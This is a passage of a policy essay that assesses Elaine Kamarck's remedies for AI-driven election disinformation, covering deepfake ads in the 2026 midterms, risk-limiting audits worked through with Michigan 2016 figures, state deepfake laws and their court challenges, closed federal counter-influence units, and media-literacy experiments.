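Much more AI content appeared in the 2026 midterms. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that spending had risen more than 3,000-fold since 2024 and that Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the advertisements. The Republicans then suffered heavy losses. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the advertisements did not win voters over. This conclusion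 is probably right, but the election result is weak evidence for it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and advertisements of any kind have small effects that a national swing can easily hide. These advertisements were also mostly open attacks by known groups, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a covert fake.

Fakes can also do harm by making it easier to deny the truth. In August 2024, Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support when people had read about the scandal, but the tactic did little when people had seen the scandal on video. The experiments ended before realistic fake video became common, so video may now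 offer less protection against such denials. Kamarck thought Russia's real target was trust in democracy, and easier denial of the truth fits her concern better than a single decisive fake does.

### Small changes to a vote count

Kamarck writes that campaigns know roughly how many votes to expect in each precinct, so old-fashioned fraud often stood out, for example when a precinct had more votes than residents. She fears that an AI system could learn these patterns and adjust totals as they come in, by amounts so small that the changes would be "nearly impossible to detect".

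Kamarck is right that small changes could be enough. Switching about 5,350 votes from Trump to Clinton would have reversed the 2016 result in Michigan. That is one in every 850 votes cast for the two candidates, and no analysis of past elections could detect one changed vote in a precinct of 850 people.

AI adds little to the task of changing vote counts, because a few lines of ordinary code could switch one vote in 850. The hard part is getting that code into the counting systems of many separate counties and towns, most of which do not connect their voting machines to the internet. Changing the totals "as they come in" would be easier but would achieve less, because election-night figures are unofficial and local officials check them against the machines' records before they certify a winner.

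Paper ballots are the more important protection, because people can recount them by hand even if sophisticated software has altered the machine's total. After the 2016 election, Wisconsin recounted its presidential ballots, many of them by hand, and Trump's lead grew by 131 votes. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in an earlier volume of its report on Russian interference, found no evidence that anyone had changed votes or manipulated voting machines in 2016.

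Almost one in five American votes had no paper record that year. By 2024, about 98 percent of votes had one, and Louisiana was the only state that still used paperless machines throughout.

### How many ballots would Michigan have had to check?

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, so Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, devised the risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample. Officials list where every ballot is stored and choose ballots at random, often by rolling dice in public, and people read them. If the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough, the audit stops. Otherwise, officials draw more ballots, up to a full hand count. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. At a limit of 10 percent, a wrong result has at least a 90 percent chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects it.

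The number of ballots needed depends on the margin and on the kind of records the machines keep. Kamarck's figures for Michigan show how much the records matter. Trump had 2,279,543 votes and Clinton 2,268,839, or 4,548,382 between them, a margin of 10,704 votes or 0.235 percent. (Including ballots for other candidates would raise both of the estimates below by about 5 percent.)

The more efficient method needs a machine record for each individual ballot, so that a person can compare the paper with what the machine recorded. If Clinton had really won or tied, the machines must have misread at least 5,352 ballots, because one misread ballot changes the margin by two votes at most. That is 0.118 percent of them. The chance that a random sample of *n* ballots contains none of the misread ones is then at most:

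(1 − 0.00118)^*n*

This falls to 10 percent when *n* is about 1,960. So if Michigan had compared roughly 2,000 ballots with their machine records and found no errors, it could have confirmed Trump's victory at a 10 percent risk limit.

Many scanners in polling places shuffle their records to keep votes secret, so officials can't match a ballot to its record. They can still check the result by drawing ballots and reading the votes on them, but this takes far more ballots. In a standard version of this method, the auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. Each Trump ballot multiplies the score by 1.00235, twice his reported share of the vote, and each Clinton ballot multiplies it by 0.99765, twice hers. If Trump had not won, the score would have at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 10, so the auditors can stop when it does.

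With the two candidates almost level, the score rises very slowly. If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score grows on average by about half the square of the margin with each ballot, and it has to reach the logarithm of 10, which is 2.303:

2.303 ÷ (0.00235² ÷ 2) ≈ 830,000 ballots

That is more than one ballot in six. The first method checks for misread ballots, which should be almost nonexistent, while the second has to establish that slightly more than half of a huge number of ballots are for Trump. If the margin were ten times as large, the first method would need about 200 ballots and the second about 8,300.

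When an election is very close and there are no individual records, counting every ballot is simpler. Georgia did this in 2020, when Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point. Its audit became a hand count of about five million ballots, which took less than a week and confirmed that he had won.

Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017. By 2024, Georgia, Nevada, Rhode Island and Virginia also had laws requiring them, Pennsylvania carried them out under state orders, and Michigan had run several. Most other states check a fixed share of precincts or machines, which may be far more than they need in a landslide and too little in a close race like Michigan's.

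### What paper does not protect

An audit of paper ballots can miss a hack if the ballots themselves are wrong. Some voters use a touchscreen machine that prints their ballot, and a hacked machine could print the wrong name. In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan set up a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. When nobody prompted the voters to check, only 6.6 percent of them told a poll worker that something was wrong. A hand count would not catch the altered votes that went unreported. Ballots that voters mark with a pen avoid this problem.

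Voter rolls and results websites are more exposed than ballots because they usually have to be online. Russian hackers got into Illinois's voter registration database in 2016, though investigators found no sign that they changed anything. An intruder who deleted names or altered addresses could cause long queues and force people to cast provisional ballots, which officials count only after checking that the voter is eligible. AI systems have become much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so an attack like this now takes less skill and time. Defenders can use the same systems to find weaknesses first, but a small county office may have nobody to do it.

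Those offices also get less help than they used to. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said that election security had improved vastly since 2016, but that the federal government had since withdrawn much of the training, free services and threat warnings it once provided. He added that many local officials would no longer accept federal help because they don't trust the federal government.

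A false result on a website can do damage without changing any votes. During Ukraine's presidential election in 2014, hackers planted software that would have made the election commission's website show a far-right candidate as the winner. Officials removed it shortly before the results were due, but Russian state television broadcast the false result anyway. An attacker might not need to break in, since a copy of an official website could fool many people. The security company Check Point found about 1,300 newly registered web addresses containing "election" in January 2026, and 2,957 containing "vote", according to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Many are no doubt harmless, but if even one fake results page spread widely on election night, some of the people who saw it would believe the true count was fraudulent.

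## What remedies did the essay propose, and what became of them?

Kamarck calls her seven remedies a "short and somewhat unsatisfactory list" because she thinks four obstacles stand in the way of regulation. The first is the idea that cyberspace lies beyond the law, which the internet theorist John Perry Barlow announced in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". The second is the view that regulation is an enemy of progress, which she links to the Clinton administration's hands-off policy. The third is that older lawmakers lack the expertise to write good rules, and the fourth is that rules about political messages conflict with America's strong protection of free speech.

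Lawmakers have since become much more willing to legislate on AI. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Free speech has been a harder obstacle to overcome, as has the hands-off tradition in Washington, where the White House released a framework in March 2026 that focused on overriding the states' AI rules.

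### Regulation

Kamarck's one example of regulation comes from Claire Finkelstein of the University of Pennsylvania, who suggested federal licences for foreign accounts that spend more than a certain amount on promotion. Kamarck saw that foreign operators would pose as Americans, which is the main problem with the proposal. A spending threshold would also have missed the Internet Research Agency's unpaid posts, which were its main way of reaching people.

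Congress never created such a licence, but the platforms have taken steps in that direction. Facebook began making political advertisers prove their identity and location in 2018. In November 2025, X started showing the country where each account is based, and users soon found that many popular accounts posing as patriotic Americans appeared to be run from abroad.

Congress has not passed a law on AI in campaigns either. The Honest Ads Act, which would extend disclosure rules for political advertising to the internet, had stalled by 2019. In May 2024, a Senate committee approved a ban on deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates, but it did not become law. That September, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI, saying the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applied regardless of the technology used.

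The clearest federal rule covers phone calls. In February 2024, after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. A campaign therefore needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an AI voice. The ruling restricts the persuasive automated caller that Kamarck imagined, but not the chatbots that campaigns now use in text messages. The FCC also fined Steve Kramer, who had commissioned the Biden calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate in June 2025.

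The states have done more. By 2025, 28 of them had laws on political deepfakes. Most of these laws require a label, and a few ban deceptive fakes near an election. Texas passed one of the first in 2019, but it covers only videos published within 30 days of an election, so it doesn't apply to a fake video of a candidate released in spring to influence voters in November.

The strictest laws have fared badly in court. In 2024, California passed one law that let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes and another that required large platforms to remove or label them. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris advertisement, challenged both. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck down both in August 2025. He found that the first violated free speech and that the second conflicted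 with Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Kohls had less success in Minnesota, which makes it a crime to spread a deceptive deepfake close to an election. In January 2025, a federal judge refused to suspend that law, partly because Kohls labelled his videos parody and so was unlikely to face prosecution. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. She also threw out a statement by the state's expert on misinformation because it cited nonexistent articles generated by ChatGPT.

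Labels are easier to defend than bans because they leave the speech in place. But Mendez also objected to California's rule that a parody must carry a label as large as the largest other text in the video, since a label that size could fill the screen. Laws that require a modest label on paid advertisements are probably the most likely to survive in court, but they would not stop a Russian network that ignores them.

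### Parties and campaigns

Kamarck puts most of her hope in the people who run elections. She argues that parties are the only American institutions with a long-term interest in winning elections, so they should supply state parties with the security technology that short-lived campaigns won't buy. Campaigns are also likely to notice deception first, because they know what their candidate said and hear what voters are being told, while the police may not act until the election is over.

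Kamarck and Donna Brazile, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), wrote a resolution along these lines for the committee's meeting in August 2018. It asked candidates to tell voters promptly about any attack on the election, unless doing so would interfere with an investigation. They modeled it on what Tom Downey did in 2000, when he was helping Al Gore prepare for a debate and someone sent him a briefing book from George W. Bush's campaign. Brazile and Kamarck recall in *Protecting democracy requires action from all of us*, published in The Hill, that Downey alerted the FBI, told the press and withdrew from the preparations. The DNC (2018) later reported that the meeting had approved 33 resolutions but did not name them.

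The resolution only urged candidates to act, and attempts to get firmer commitments had mixed results. The DNC and Priorities USA, the leading Democratic fundraising group outside the party, promised not to use hacked material in 2020. Republican groups had not when BuzzFeed News published *Democrats' Top Super PAC Pledges Not To Use Hacked Material*. In June 2019, the Association of State Democratic Committees (ASDC) voted unanimously to ask the DNC for a party-wide framework against fake accounts, bots, deepfakes and stolen documents. Joe Biden made a similar pledge for his own campaign.

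The DNC refused to act on the request. According to the Star Tribune's *Democrats wrestle with how to disavow disinformation ahead of 2020 vote* (2019), some Democrats feared that a pledge would put them at a disadvantage against Donald Trump, who had shared doctored videos. The Republican National Committee took no formal position.

The closest thing to a second Downey case came in 2024, when Iranian hackers stole documents from the Trump campaign and emailed extracts to people associated with Biden's campaign. The FBI found no sign that anyone had replied, and Harris's campaign, which had taken over from Biden's, said it had not used the material. This was half of what Kamarck wanted, because the public learned of the emails from the federal government rather than from the recipients, though the campaign said the emails had looked like spam.

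Kamarck also suggests two punishments, neither of which has caught on. Parties could withhold money from candidates who "sit idly by" while damaging stories about their opponents spread, and the law could make it a crime not to report dirty tricks. The first would be hard to apply fairly because the "negative information" she describes may be true. The second would force people to speak, which American courts rarely allow, and prosecutors would have to prove what a busy campaign knew and when.

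### When the parties make the fakes

Kamarck wanted the parties to police campaigns that use dirty tricks or keep quiet about them. By the 2026 midterms, party committees were making deepfakes themselves. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, released a fake video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had said to a reporter, but not on camera. The committee released a deepfake of James Talarico the following March. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the video, in which he appears to call "radicalised white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat and then add, "So true."

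Withholding party money can't deter this kind of advertisement, because the committee that would withhold the money is paying for it. A duty to report tricks also doesn't help much when the sponsor has published the fake under its own name.

Outside groups and candidates did the same. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that Citizens for Sanity, a Republican group, spent a six-figure sum on a campaign showing a fake Talarico singing in a dress. An ad in a Kentucky primary showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen, and opened with a disclosure that it was satire made with AI. Democrats used AI too. Critics accused Jasmine Crockett, who ran in the Texas Senate primary, of using it to make a crowd look bigger.

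Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by 4 September, with $80 million spent on them. By 11 October they had found 220, and the spending had reached $137 million. The total for the midterms was $187 million, as Deck reported. That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, so campaigns must have spent only about $60,000 on such advertisements that year. Even the 2026 total is less than 2 percent of the more than $10 billion that forecasters expected political advertisers to spend over the two years. The count also includes uses as mild as replacing stock footage, so it overstates spending on deception.

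Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI videos had no disclosure. Many of those videos broke no law. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this to a patchwork of state legislation.

The Democrats who opposed a pledge in 2019 were right that the other side would not hold back. But the 2026 advertisements do not seem to have won over many voters, so restraint may hurt a party less than those Democrats feared. The Washington Examiner, citing Axios, reported in June that Democrats planned to restrict or ban AI in political advertisements if they won big in November. Such a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and would then face the same free speech challenges as California's laws.

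### People in the system

Under her fourth remedy, "Protect the vote", Kamarck describes how AI could alter vote counts but proposes no measure against it. The states addressed the threat themselves with paper ballots and audits.

Kamarck's fifth remedy, keeping "real human beings in the system", has two parts, the first of which concerns campaign staff. Robby Mook, Hillary Clinton's campaign manager, trusted his algorithms over experienced organisers who questioned them. Kamarck thinks that with a stronger presence in Wayne County, the campaign would have noticed the message that Clinton and Trump were no different and answered it in person. She writes that voters "respond best to real people".

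That is a good argument for using organisers to find out what voters are hearing, and there is solid evidence that door-to-door canvassing gets some people to vote. The evidence that it changes minds is much weaker. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact in general elections, including visits and calls, had an average persuasive effect of zero. Organisers in Detroit might have persuaded discouraged Democrats to vote, which was Kamarck's concern, but they probably would not have persuaded many voters to switch candidates.

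The second part is about judging the news. Kamarck praises NewsGuard, a company co-founded by the publisher Steven Brill. It had journalists rate 4,500 websites on nine criteria, on the grounds that bad actors would always get around an algorithm. Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested the ratings on a sample of more than 3,000 Americans, asking a randomly chosen group to install NewsGuard's browser extension. Most people rarely visit the sites that the labels warn about, and the ratings did not measurably improve the quality of the average person's news or reduce belief in false claims. However, the heaviest readers of unreliable news did shift towards better sources.

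NewsGuard has had more influence through advertisers, who use its ratings to decide which sites to avoid, and this made it a political target. Conservative outlets with low scores, notably Newsmax, accused it of bias. NewsGuard replied that it applies the same published criteria to every site and gives some conservative sites high scores. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating NewsGuard. It also approved a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on terms that restrict their use of such ratings. NewsGuard sued the commission in February 2026, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

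### Intelligence work

Kamarck wanted the intelligence agencies to devote the same resources to countering hostile actors online as they did to countering nuclear proliferation. The government built up specialised units, but their funding never came near that level. The State Department's Global Engagement Center had a budget of about $61 million a year, while the Energy Department alone spends more than $2 billion on preventing proliferation. Since the end of 2024, the government has closed or cut back the main units.

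| Unit | Work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI (2017) | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election security staff, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (2018) | Helped local officials protect their systems and answer false claims | The agency put its disinformation staff on leave in February 2025 and cut funding for a service that shared warnings among election offices |
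| Foreign Malign Influence Center (2022) | Brought together the intelligence agencies' findings | Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that she would wind it down |
| Global Engagement Center, State Department (2016) | Exposed foreign propaganda abroad | Congress let it expire in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025 |

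Republicans argued that officials in some of these units had pressed platforms to remove lawful posts by Americans. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case over that complaint because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries, so it never decided whether officials had gone too far. Concern about such pressure is a much better reason to limit what officials may ask of platforms than to stop looking for Russian operations.

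The National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command still work against foreign hackers and propagandists. On the day of the 2018 midterms, Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access. But the government has lost much of its capacity to warn the public quickly. In October 2024, when a video appeared to show someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots marked for Trump, three federal agencies announced within about a day that Russians had made it. In October 2026, university researchers, private companies and journalists did much of the work of exposing the fake about Talarico. They can recognise a network's habits but can't intercept its messages.

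### Teaching people to judge the news

Kamarck's last remedy is education. She says Americans are already good at judging advertisements for consumer products, and hopes that courses like the one at Stony Brook University in New York will make them as careful with news. When someone asked her at a September 2024 Brookings event, *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation*, how well digital literacy programmes disrupted the spread of disinformation, she replied, "We don't know that yet."

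When Andrew Guess and colleagues showed Americans Facebook's short list of tips for spotting false news, the share who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32 to 24 percent. Part of the effect remained several weeks later. The tips also made people slightly more sceptical of true headlines. In India, the tips helped a well-educated online sample but not a rural one.

Longer courses sometimes work where tips fail. Sumitra Badrinathan gave people in the Indian state of Bihar an hour of training at home before the 2019 election, and found no overall improvement in their ability to spot false stories. She and her colleagues later tested a course of four classroom sessions over about 14 weeks, in an experiment with more than 13,000 teenage students in Bihar. The course improved students' ability to tell true from false by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a student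 from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The gain lasted at least four months.

These trials measure how people judge headlines. Kamarck's answer to the question she was asked is still right, because nobody has shown that such courses slow the spread of disinformation through a country or protect an election. The usual advice to look a claim up can also backfire. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who searched online for information about a false news story became about 19 percent more likely to believe it, partly because the search led them to other unreliable pages. Voters who looked up the accusation against Talarico during its first day faced the same problem, because Google's AI was repeating it.

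### Kamarck's second list

Kamarck had changed her emphasis by 2024, when she and Darrell West published *Lies that Kill*, a book for ordinary citizens. At its launch she talked first about money and said little about the duties of campaigns. Alex Jones, the broadcaster who claimed that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was staged, had made a fortune from his audience, as the victims' families showed when they sued him. Kamarck concluded that disinformation would be hard to get rid of while it paid so well. The profit motive also fits the foreign clickbait in the Sanders groups better than her 2018 account did.

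Kamarck's first step towards removing the profit was to require social media companies to register accounts under real names. This would not have affected Jones, who always used his own name. South Korea required large websites to verify their users' identities from 2007, and its regulator found that malicious comments fell by only about one percentage point. The country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. An American version would probably be struck down too, because the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995. It would also do little against Russians who steal real people's identities.

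Kamarck also argued that much of the law needed already exists, including defamation law, and West added consumer fraud law. The Sandy Hook families won defamation judgments of more than $1 billion, but only in 2022, ten years after the shooting, and then struggled to collect. West thought prosecutors had enough laws but too few people who could investigate crimes online. Kamarck still saw a place for new penalties, and cited Minnesota's fines of up to $10,000 for deepfakes.

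Kamarck's most practical new idea was for election officials to flood the public with accurate information. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, was organising tours of voting centres and showing the count on video around the clock. Michigan's secretary of state posted online a false claim about who could vote, with "false" stamped across it in red. John Carey and colleagues have since found, in experiments in the United States and Brazil, that explaining an election's safeguards in advance increases confidence in the result, as do corrections from people who seem to be speaking against their own side's interest.

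A member of the audience objected that some secretaries of state had themselves denied the 2020 election result. Kamarck replied that there were only about six, mostly in states too Republican to be close. That reduces the risk to the outcome of a presidential race, but voters there also need someone they can trust to explain how their ballots are counted.
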